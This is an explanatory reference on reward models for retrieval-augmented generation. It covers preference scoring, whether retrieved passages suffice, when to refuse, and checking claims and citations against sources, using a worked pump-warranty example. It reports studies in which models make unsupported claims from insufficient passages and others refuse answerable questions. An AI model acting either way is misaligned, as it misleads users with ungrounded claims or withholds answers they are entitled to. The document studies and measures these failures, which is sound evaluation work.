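# Reward models for retrieval-augmented generation: judging faithfulness, relevance and refusal

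## What a reward model does and what retrieved passages change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system, or retriever, picks a few passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's product manuals, and places them next to the question in the prompt. A language model then responds to that prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained their model with the five or ten best matches for each question. Part of the appeal was that anyone can inspect the passages or replace them with newer ones, which is hard to do with parametric knowledge, meaning what a model knows from its training.

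A model can still draw on its parametric knowledge when it is given retrieved passages, though. In one test set, Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. That helps a user who only wants the right answer, but it is less welcome to someone who has to check whether the answer rests on the passages, because a true claim may have no source that a reader could look up.

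A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate answer and scores the answer, in the simplest case with a single number that is higher for a better answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the usual way to build one is to take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. The reward model is used in place of human raters, who are too slow and expensive to consult about every answer.

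Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, list three uses for the score:

- **Picking an answer.** The system writes several answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection.
- **Making training data.** The scores sort a pile of answers into good ones to imitate, or into preference pairs, each made of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.
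- **Reinforcement learning.** The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm such as PPO (or GRPO, which comes up later) adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since the reward model is only accurate on text that resembles what it saw in training.

Best-of-N selection is harder for a reward model than a single comparison, because one bad answer with an inflated score is enough to make the selection wrong. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on whether they could match an answer's style to a user's stated wishes. The best plain scoring model ordered 70% of pairs correctly but found the right answer among four only 49% of the time.

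### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale, so the training data for reward models consists mostly of preference pairs. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

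$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first answer about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give about 82%, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater preferred the answer that scored 2.0, and 1.70 if the rater preferred the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the score as an absolute measurement.

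That warning matters more in RAG than in chat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. In RAG the prompt includes the passages, so training only determines comparisons between answers to the same question with the same passages. If an answer scores 1.3 with one set of passages and 0.9 with another, the first set doesn't necessarily support it better. A developer who wants a cut-off, such as "decline to answer if nothing scores above 1", has to calibrate it separately.

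### Three kinds of reward model

A **discriminative** reward model, the kind described so far, outputs a scalar score and is usually trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. It is fast because it doesn't generate text. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues chose this kind for RAG in *RAGferee* (2025), partly because training a policy requires a great many scores.

A **generative** reward model writes its verdict in words. A developer can show it two answers and ask which is better, or show it one and ask for a grade, often with an explanation. A hybrid approach asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Written verdicts are easier for a person to check, but they can be unstable. When a model sees two answers side by side, their order can sway it, so careful tests run each pair in both orders. The wording of the prompt can also affect the verdict. In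 tests by Zhou and Li, a 235-billion-parameter model that wrote out a ranking of four answers was about as accurate on pairs as the best scalar model, which had 8 billion parameters. But when the prompt was paraphrased, the larger model's ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time, against 58% for the scalar model.

An **implicit** reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that needs some explaining. The older route to a preference-trained policy has two stages: fit a reward model to the pairs, then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the second stage has a known solution on paper. Given any reward and the usual penalty for drift, the best possible policy is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Read backwards, this means that a policy's probabilities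 already encode a reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model. The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a separate score. This trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. After training, an answer's score is how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model.

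Implicit and discriminative reward models behave differently enough to treat separately, although *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies implicit models as discriminative because both only output numbers. Zhou and Li compared two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. The one with an explicit score ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO-trained one.

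*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker performance of implicit reward models to their reliance on the particular words in an answer. Raising the score of one answer may do nothing for a paraphrase of it, or may even lower the paraphrase's score. The paper also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to write good answers as well as recognise them, and found that this was not the reason. On a graph puzzle whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check, the implicit model told right solutions from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model, even though it could not produce a single right solution itself. Implicit models also did as well as explicit ones or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. Their reliance on wording looks like a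 problem for RAG, because a claim and its paraphrase have exactly the same support in the passages.

Many evaluations leave out the starting model and score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Every extra token lowers the sum, so short answers tend to score higher, and "the documents do not say" is usually among the shortest. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, therefore used the average log-probability per token on their own legal test.

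### What the passages change

An ordinary reward model scores an answer given the question. RAG needs a contextual reward model, which scores an answer given both the question and the retrieved passages. The same answer can therefore be the best candidate with one set of passages and the worst with another.

This reference uses one invented example throughout. A customer asks, "How long is the warranty on this pump, and does it cover the seals?" The retriever returns two passages. The first gives the warranty on this pump as 24 months. The second is about an older model, whose warranty covers seals. The table shows how four candidate answers fare with both passages in the prompt, and then with the first passage removed.

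| Candidate | Both passages present | First passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** 24 months; the documents do not state whether seals are covered | Best: supported, and open about the gap | "24 months" has no support |
| **B.** 24 months; seals are covered | Seal claim borrowed from the older model | Neither claim has support |
| **C.** The documents do not contain the answer | Withholds the 24 months, which are there | Best: nothing here answers for this pump |
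| **D.** The warranty passage, copied word for word | Supported, but silent on seals | Repeats a text that is no longer there |

With both passages present, a reasonable order is A, D, B, C. This order follows *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which compares such answers first on whether refusing was right, then on faithfulness to the passages, then completeness, then conciseness. C goes last because it refuses entirely, although the passages answer part of the question. A and D rank above B because the passages support everything in them, and A ranks above D because it deals with the seals.

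The bottom of that order is open to dispute. Xu and colleagues divide questions into those the passages can answer and those they can't, but the passages answer only half of the pump question. A manufacturer that would have to honour B's promise about the seals might well prefer C. B's fault is that nothing in the passages supports that promise. The promise may still be true, since the company could easily have carried the seal cover over to the new pump.

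Without the first passage, C goes from last to first. A's "24 months" is as true as before, but the passages no longer support it. The order of the other three hardly matters now. Franzone and colleagues use the rule that when the passages can't answer the question, declining beats any attempt and two attempts tie.

The four answers are identical in both situations, so a reward model that sees only the question and the answer must give each answer the same score in both. But A should score higher than C when the passage is present and lower when it is gone, so the model must be wrong in at least one situation. More training of the same sort won't help. Suppose the training data contain both pairs, A over C and C over A, with the passages stripped out. If d is A's score minus C's, the total loss is −ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0, where the model gives each answer a 50% chance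 of being the better one.

Coman and colleagues trained four reward models on RAG preference pairs, then trained them again without the passages. On a benchmark where guessing gets 50%, accuracy fell from between 70% and 75.5% to between 52% and 57%. The pairs for the second round were also selected without regard to whether the answers agreed with the passages, so some of the drop may come from the different pairs. Still, a drop nearly to chance is what one would expect if the passages carry most of the information needed to choose between the answers.

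Putting the passages in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a reward model uses them. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four generative models pairs of answers along with source texts of increasing length. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, but all four scored below 50% at 4,000 tokens, a length that a few long passages can reach. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to judge qualities of the answer itself, such as helpfulness and safety, without connecting it to the relevant parts of the text.

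### Where the subject comes from

Reward models developed alongside chatbots, and their training data reflect this. A typical dataset is HelpSteer3, which *AdaJudge* (2026) describes as about 40,500 preference pairs built on real conversational prompts and labelled by human raters. A model trained on such data learns what a helpful, well-written reply looks like. For a while it was unclear whether this would transfer to judging answers that must be based on given passages.

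In December 2024 Jin, Yuan and colleagues published *RAG-RewardBench*, the first benchmark of reward models on RAG answers. The best of the 45 models they tested got 78.3% of the pairs right. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2025, was harder. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% under a rule that counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers swap places. In September 2025 Coman and colleagues trained specialised reward models on only 4,000 RAG preference pairs. A year later Franzone and colleagues applied the approach to law. They posed the same questions about Victorian criminal law with and without the supporting passage, and the preferred response switched from answering to declining when the passage was removed.

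## Judging whether the passages are enough to answer

To rank the four pump answers, a reward model must first check whether the passages contain what the customer asked for. This check needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before any answer exists.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if a reader could draw at least one plausible answer from the information in them. Much later work starts from this definition. To be plausible, an answer needs to be little more than the right kind, such as a place when the question is about a birthplace. Nobody has to know the true answer, so the test can be used on live questions, but passages with a false answer also count as sufficient. For example, a manual that misprints the pump's warranty as 42 months is still sufficient for a question about the warranty's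 length.

The reader may combine facts but may not guess missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless the passages also state that all of her children were born there. An ambiguity also makes the passages insufficient unless they resolve it. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a second passage about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would show that this Paris is in France.

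Relevant passages are not always sufficient to answer a question, though relevance and sufficiency are easy to confuse. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another gives his year of birth, so together they are sufficient. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, both passages are still about *Parasite*, but neither gives the birth year. Neither of the original two would be sufficient alone, which is why *SURE-RAG* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages.

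A search returns its best matches even when the collection has no answer, so getting results doesn't show that the passages are enough. Counting the words a question shares with a passage helps mainly when the two are unrelated. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues found that word overlap could tell answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99.3% of pairs, but in only 57.3% when the unanswerable questions were written about the same passage, where chance is 50%.

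### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the passages are enough to answer a question. The model lists the smaller questions it must answer first, including any about assumptions hidden in the original question. It answers them one by one, then writes an explanation and a yes-or-no label. On 115 hand-labelled cases, it was right 93% of the time with a worked example in the prompt and 87% without one. Simply searching the passages for the reference answer's words got 81%, but requires a reference answer. The test set is small, so 93% means eight mistakes, and another sample could easily have moved the figure by several points.

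The researchers also used a cheaper model that reads the passages in chunks and accepts the set if any chunk is sufficient. It can wrongly reject a set when the facts needed for the answer are in different chunks, as the two *Parasite* facts might be.

A harder test came in September 2026. Chen and colleagues built pairs from six datasets, each with a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, and measured how often a method scored the sufficient one higher. The Joren prompt, run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reached 78.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from the yes-or-no label. On 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, both versions got the same label, and each such tie counts as half right. Their own method, RINSE, gives a graded score by adding up three signals:

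- whether the passages match every part of the question;
- whether any passage contains text that a question-answering model prefers to "no answer";
- whether a small language model's internal state, after reading the passages together, resembles its state on sufficient ones.

RINSE averaged 83.7% and took about 37 milliseconds per question. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 68.4%, below GPT-6 Luna's 79.9%, so its lead depends on what makes the evidence insufficient.

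The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether a system should search again. It accepted 6.44% of insufficient sets of passages but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. In a search loop, a wrong rejection leads to one more search. If a reward used the same labels, each wrong rejection would favour a refusal over a good answer.

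### The four outcomes

The passages are either sufficient or not, and the model either answers or refuses. Two of the four combinations are errors.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient passages** | Right decision, though the answer may still be wrong | Over-refusal |
| **Insufficient passages** | Over-answering | Right decision |

Any test has to report both errors, because a model that declines everything never over-answers.

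Joren and colleagues ran five models from 2024 on their hand-labelled cases. With sufficient passages, the models refused between 1.6% and 11.1% of the time. With insufficient passages, they refused 50% to 73% of the time, and between 15% and 40% of their responses were wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of wrong answers was 3.2% with sufficient passages and 36.5% with insufficient ones. Supplying passages seemed to make models less likely to refuse. In a separate comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions when it had no passages and 52% when it had some.

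Those models are now old, but newer ones still over-answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the cases with insufficient documents, and one refused 29.7% of the cases with sufficient documents. Larger models also struggle when the passages are close to the topic. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 227 business questions with related but inadequate documents. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, did best and refused 42.7% of them, while the worst reported result was 6.6%.

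Joren and colleagues advise against always refusing when the passages are insufficient. On larger benchmarks, they found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model could answer without the passages or supply the one fact they lacked. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

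Chen and colleagues object to training refusal on whether answers turn out correct. They argue that this teaches a model to answer whenever it has memorized the answer, regardless of the passages in the prompt. This objection seems the stronger one for a contextual reward model, which has to judge whether the passages support the answer.

Published refusal rates can also be misleading, because many tests call a question answerable if the answer is anywhere in the collection, whether or not the retriever finds it. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked 100 questions about Korean policy reports, and a plain RAG system refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. Many of those refusals may have been right given the passages in the prompt. In about half of them, the retriever had found none of the passages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and it had found all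 of them in only one refusal per run.

### Kinds of defective evidence

Evidence can fail in several ways, and a model that notices a missing fact may overlook a false assumption in the question. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, distinguish six kinds of defect. The pump can illustrate each of them:

| Defect | Pump version |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The pump" could mean either of two models |
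| Contradiction | One passage gives 24 months, another 12 |
| Missing information | No passage gives the length |
| False premise | The customer asks about the diesel engine of an electric pump |
| Wrong level of detail | The passages give only a range for all pumps |
| Opinion sought from facts | The customer asks which pump looks better, and the passages list dimensions |

The researchers started from questions that strong models could already answer and damaged the question or the passages with 176 kinds of edit. The edits come in three strengths, and the weakest leave the question answerable to test for over-refusal. Several language models wrote the edits, and the researchers kept only the items that all of them approved. This produced 1,600 items with short answers and single passages, and 1,506 with several documents. A human expert checked 180 of each and approved 93.1% of the single-passage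 items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason for it. On the items that called for refusal, the best scores were 73.0% with single passages, by Claude 4 Sonnet, and 47.4% with several documents, by DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-passage cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones and often named the wrong defect. Across models, "missing information" was used as a catch-all and made up a quarter of all predictions. Models found the wrong level of detail hardest to identify. Longer reasoning barely helped Claude 4 Sonnet, while preference training with DPO improved refusal in the OLMo models at every size tested.

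*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a framework that takes a company's or researcher's own document collection and, without altering the documents, writes requests that the system should not simply answer. The requests can be underspecified, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, ask for a format such as a photo, raise safety concerns, or ask for something outside the collection. The last kind best fits refusal in the sense used here, and the safety requests fall outside it. To write out-of-collection questions, the framework takes facts from recent news and checks that the closest passages in the collection don't contain them.

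A judge then decides whether each response is acceptable for its kind of request. For example, an acceptable response to an underspecified question can be a refusal, a request for clarification or a balanced answer. On a collection built from the TriviaQA dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary questions about equally well (84.8% and 85.2% correct), but GPT-4o's responses to the unanswerable requests were acceptable 52.5% of the time and Claude's 77.0%. Claude responded acceptably to 95% of out-of-collection questions but only 30% of underspecified ones.

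The prompt made a large difference. On TriviaQA, a more cautious prompt raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 53.2% to 84.3% without worsening performance on ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the strictest prompt raised acceptable responses from 61.7% to 88.0% but lowered correct answers to ordinary questions from 49.0% to 16.0%. A developer who tested only unanswerable requests would have missed this drop and chosen the strictest prompt.

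### Partly covered questions

Under the definition from Joren and colleagues, the two pump passages are insufficient because they contain no information about this pump's seals. A rule that calls for refusal when passages are insufficient would rank candidate C, the full refusal, above candidate A, which gives the 24 months and notes the missing information.

A prompt in *MARA* (2026) lets a model label the passages "partially sufficient", which helps a little but doesn't record which part is missing. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) checks the evidence against what the question requires and names any requirement that is still unmet, which in the pump example would be the seals.

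Passages can also be relevant to a question but too general to answer it. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages that named only the wider family of diseases. Compared with pages that named neither the disease nor its family, these pages cut refusals by 13.8 percentage points across three models, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. The effect remained when the researchers edited the same page in two ways, with 17.4 points fewer refusals when they replaced the disease with its family name than when they deleted the sentence. Telling models to refuse in such cases did not solve the problem. However, the main test was multiple choice and offered only specific diseases or "not enough information", so models could not give the most useful reply, which is to name the family and say that the page doesn't specify the disease.

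*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) reports a pilot that scores each part of a question separately. It uses five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. Each question has six versions of the reference material, covering one, two or all three parts, which makes 30 cases. Partial versions are meant to include a trap, a tempting conclusion about a part they don't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, with and without an added instruction to use only the material and point out any gaps.

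Without the instruction, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama about 90%. With it, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama now withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered. Explicit instructions helped much less in Miao and colleagues' study, where only two of 13 models became significantly better at refusing. The settings differ a good deal, since Mohammadi's material is short and has a clear boundary, while the business prompts had long lists of other demands. Miao and colleagues also compared questions that had such instructions with different questions that did not, so their result is weaker evidence about the instructions' effect.

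The faults that remained in the pilot were smaller and harder to spot. A model would turn "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". The judge, itself Claude Haiku 4.5, often missed these. In the last round of hand checks it agreed with Mohammadi on 20 of 30 parts, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on 22. Mohammadi then had Sonnet score all the responses again:

| Share of parts handled correctly | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
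|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 87% | 81% |

Without the instruction, Claude led by 10 points under the first judge, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. Under the second judge, it trailed by 2 points, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead. The instruction helped a lot under both judges, so that finding is safer than Claude's lead. But it still comes from only 30 cases and two models. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same model family.

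Mohammadi also scored 20 hand-labelled responses with RAGAS, a common tool that measures the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. Fifteen contained an unsupported claim and five did not. All 20 scored below the maximum, and no cut-off separated the two groups. One reason is that RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. In the pump example, candidates A and B would get the same score because each makes one supported statement, about the 24 months, and one that counts as unsupported, even though A honestly reports a gap and B invents a promise about seals.

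### What a good refusal contains

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) describes what a model should do when a user asks about a company's finances but uploads the wrong report. The model should say that the document can't answer the question, explain the mismatch, and suggest what document is needed, without filling the gap from general knowledge. The paper's judge grades refusals from 1 to 6, with 4 as the lowest passing grade and higher grades for more helpful feedback. All 24 models tested were better at answering than at refusing in this way.

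When the passages answer only part of the question, a good refusal still includes the part they support. For the pump, it might read: "The warranty is 24 months. The documents do not say whether it covers the seals; they mention coverage for seals only on an older model. The full warranty terms should answer this."

A yes-or-no refusal label does not fit such a reply. Labelling it "yes" groups it with C, which tells the customer nothing, while labelling it "no" groups it with B as a case of over-answering. Khoeurn and colleagues had this problem with their policy questions. Their own system mostly responded to unanswerable questions by admitting a gap and then offering related information, so it looked careful or careless depending on how one counted those replies. The judge's yes-or-no verdict on refusals matched human reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases. The researchers switched to three labels: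 clean refusal, hedge and answer.

Three labels still aren't enough for the pump example. The researchers assign them by looking for set phrases, and a reply that admits something is not stated is labeled a hedge. Candidate A would therefore get the same label as "the documents do not say, but seals are usually covered". Mohammadi's rules separate the two, because a hedge there doesn't excuse the claim that follows it. C also fails under these rules because it doesn't give the 24 months. But a reply can skip a part of the question that the passages don't cover, so A ties with D, which copies the warranty passage and never mentions the seals.

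## Checking claims against the passages

Unlike the sufficiency check, a faithfulness check needs an answer to work on. It usually has four steps: split the answer into claims, find the passages that bear on each claim, decide whether they support it, and combine the decisions into a score. RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues introduced in *Ragas* (2023), uses a prompted judge for this. One prompt asks the judge to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. Another gives it the passages and asks, for each statement, for a brief explanation and then a yes or no on whether the passages support it. The score is the share of statements that get a yes:

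$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Here S is the set of statements and V is the set of those that the judge accepts.

In the pump example, candidate B scores 1/2, because the passages support the 24 months but not the seal cover. Candidate A also scores 1/2 if the judge rejects its remark about the gap, as RAGAS did with such remarks in Mohammadi's pilot. A judge that accepted the remark as a true description of the passages would give A 2/2.

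### How each step affects the score

The number of claims depends on which model extracts them. When *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models extract claims from articles, GPT-4o extracted 22.4 per article on average, and the other five averaged between 14.0 and 15.9. One unsupported claim lowers the score by about 7 points out of 100 if there are 14 claims, but by 4.5 if there are 22. Scores are therefore hard to compare when different models extract the claims.

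Repetition has a similar effect. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) shows the full calculation for a question about the code that cancels unwanted phone services. GPT-4o-mini split a two-sentence answer into four statements and accepted all four, for a score of 1.0. Two of the four contain the same instruction to use the code. The repetition didn't change this score, but repeating a supported claim can make an error count for less. An answer with one supported claim and one invented claim scores 0.5, but it scores 0.75 if the supported claim appears three times.

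The evidence is mixed on whether splitting is worth the extra work. Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, each with one answer written from the page and one written without it. RAGAS's scores matched human annotators' preferred answer 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was asked for a score from 0 to 10 and 54% when it was asked to pick the more faithful answer. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small trained checker, tested splitting single sentences further into facts. This raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6% and roughly doubled the cost. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from checking an answer sentence by sentence, and splitting the sentences further adds little.

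A sentence can also become unclear when a checker reads it alone. "It also covers the seals" does not identify the pump, so a checker might match it to the passage about the older model. *MiniCheck* reports a test in which GPT-4 rewrote sentences to stand on their own. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. The paper still describes this step as likely to matter in RAG.

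Tools also differ in how many passages they check a claim against at once. RAGAS shows the judge all the passages together. The MiniCheck model compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. It would therefore reject a claim about when the director of *Parasite* was born if one passage named the director and another gave his birth date. A developer can join the passages into one document, but none of the datasets in the MiniCheck paper required this, so its results don't show how well it works.

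The last step is usually to take an average. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted research assistant, averages over answers, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with twenty. An answer with nineteen supported claims and one false one still scores 0.95. A stricter rule would pass an answer only if every claim has support, but then the judge's mistakes add up. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the weakest on up to 28.6%. Even at a 10% error rate, if the errors are independent, a judge has only a 35% chance of judging every sentence in a ten-sentence answer correctly.

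### Trained checkers and prompted judges

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. It takes a document and a sentence and returns a score that works like the probability that the document supports the sentence. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. Most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the cut-off make little difference.

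The researchers built part of its training data to teach it to combine facts. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then worked them into a document. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers made 14,000 examples with this method and a related one that starts from real documents, and added 21,000 from an existing dataset on whether one text follows from another.

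On ten datasets with human labels, MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing gets 50%. Running the 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. These are 2024 models and prices, but a 400-fold difference in cost matters when a training run needs many scores. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck got 86.2% on one and 59.0% on another, a set of expert-written questions where GPT-4 did no better. MiniCheck also gives no reasons, so a developer who wants to know which part of a sentence failed still has to split the sentence.

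Newer results are higher, but they also vary with the kind of text. *FaithLens* (2025) presents a trained checker that averages 86.4 over 12 datasets, most of them from an expanded version of the MiniCheck collection. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier average because the datasets differ. *MuninAI* uses MiniCheck because sending private documents to an outside judge would have defeated the purpose of self-hosting. It first tests MiniCheck on 120 responses in which people had marked the unsupported parts. On question answering, MiniCheck reached an AUROC of 0.950, meaning that it would score a faithful response above an unfaithful one 95% of the time. On the other two tasks in the set, it reached 0.708 and 0.723.

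Prompted judges cost more, and the most expensive ones are not clearly the best. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 624 claims, each with a cited web page, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. The judges were scored on whether they could tell if the page supported the claim, using F1, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the good citations and few bad ones. Their scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping margins of error.

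The judges erred mostly by rejecting good citations. The researchers had planted errors in about 60% of the claims, and the judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of these, depending on the kind of error. But they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the good citations. A reward from such a judge would often penalize a policy for a claim that the cited source supports. The exact rates are uncertain because only about 115 of the 624 citations were good and all came from a single long report.

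Human labels are imperfect too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems. The model and the assessors gave the same label 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch, and 72% when they edited the model's labels. Another person then rechecked cases of disagreement and agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original assessor. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the human labels, and the 72% may be partly due to assessors accepting labels that were already there.

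### Checking citations

If an answer cites its sources, the checker can compare each claim with just the passages cited for it. The most widely used measures come from ALCE, and *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) evaluates them against human labels. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 12 studies that used the whole ALCE framework.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes ALCE's two scores, **citation recall** for each statement and **citation precision** for each citation. A statement gets full recall if its cited passages together support it, and zero otherwise. A statement with no citation therefore gets zero even when a retrieved passage supports it. Precision checks for redundant citations. In the version that *ALiiCE* (2024) gives, a citation is redundant if it doesn't support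 the statement alone but the remaining citations do. If all the citations together fail to support the statement, each one scores zero.

Suppose an answer gives the pump's warranty as 24 months and cites both passages. The passage about this pump is enough on its own to support the claim, so recall is 1, but the citation to the older model's passage is redundant, so precision is 1/2. If the answer cited only the older model's passage, both scores would be 0. ALiiCE applies the same test to each claim within a sentence, so in "24 months, and the seals are covered" it would check the two claims separately, each against its own citations.

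The redundancy test is the less reliable of the two. ALCE uses a small model to judge whether one text follows from another, and that model can't detect partial support. Its judgements agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* argues that the rule itself may also penalise answers with many citations too heavily, and redefines precision so that a model can cite everything relevant. Which rule is better depends on whether the reader wants fewer citations to check or a second source for a claim.

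*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a scheme in which assessors grade each sentence as having full, partial or no support. To save effort, they check only the first document cited, so a sentence that needs two documents can't get full credit. The automatic grader was GPT-OSS 120B, the model that rejected 47% of good citations in the test by Leung and colleagues.

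A citation can also be on topic without supporting the claim. One of Leung and colleagues' examples calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The citation should pass for topic and fail for support, but judges often confused the two. Every judge was too strict about topic, passing between 43% and 72% of citations when 79% should have passed. The prompt may be part of the reason, since its question about topic also covered whether the page provided supporting information.

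### Supported or merely not contradicted

Passages can support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) reports these three cases separately. MiniCheck treats both contradicted and open claims as unsupported. By default, DeepEval's *Faithfulness* metric passes any claim that "does not contradict" the passages, including those the passages leave open.

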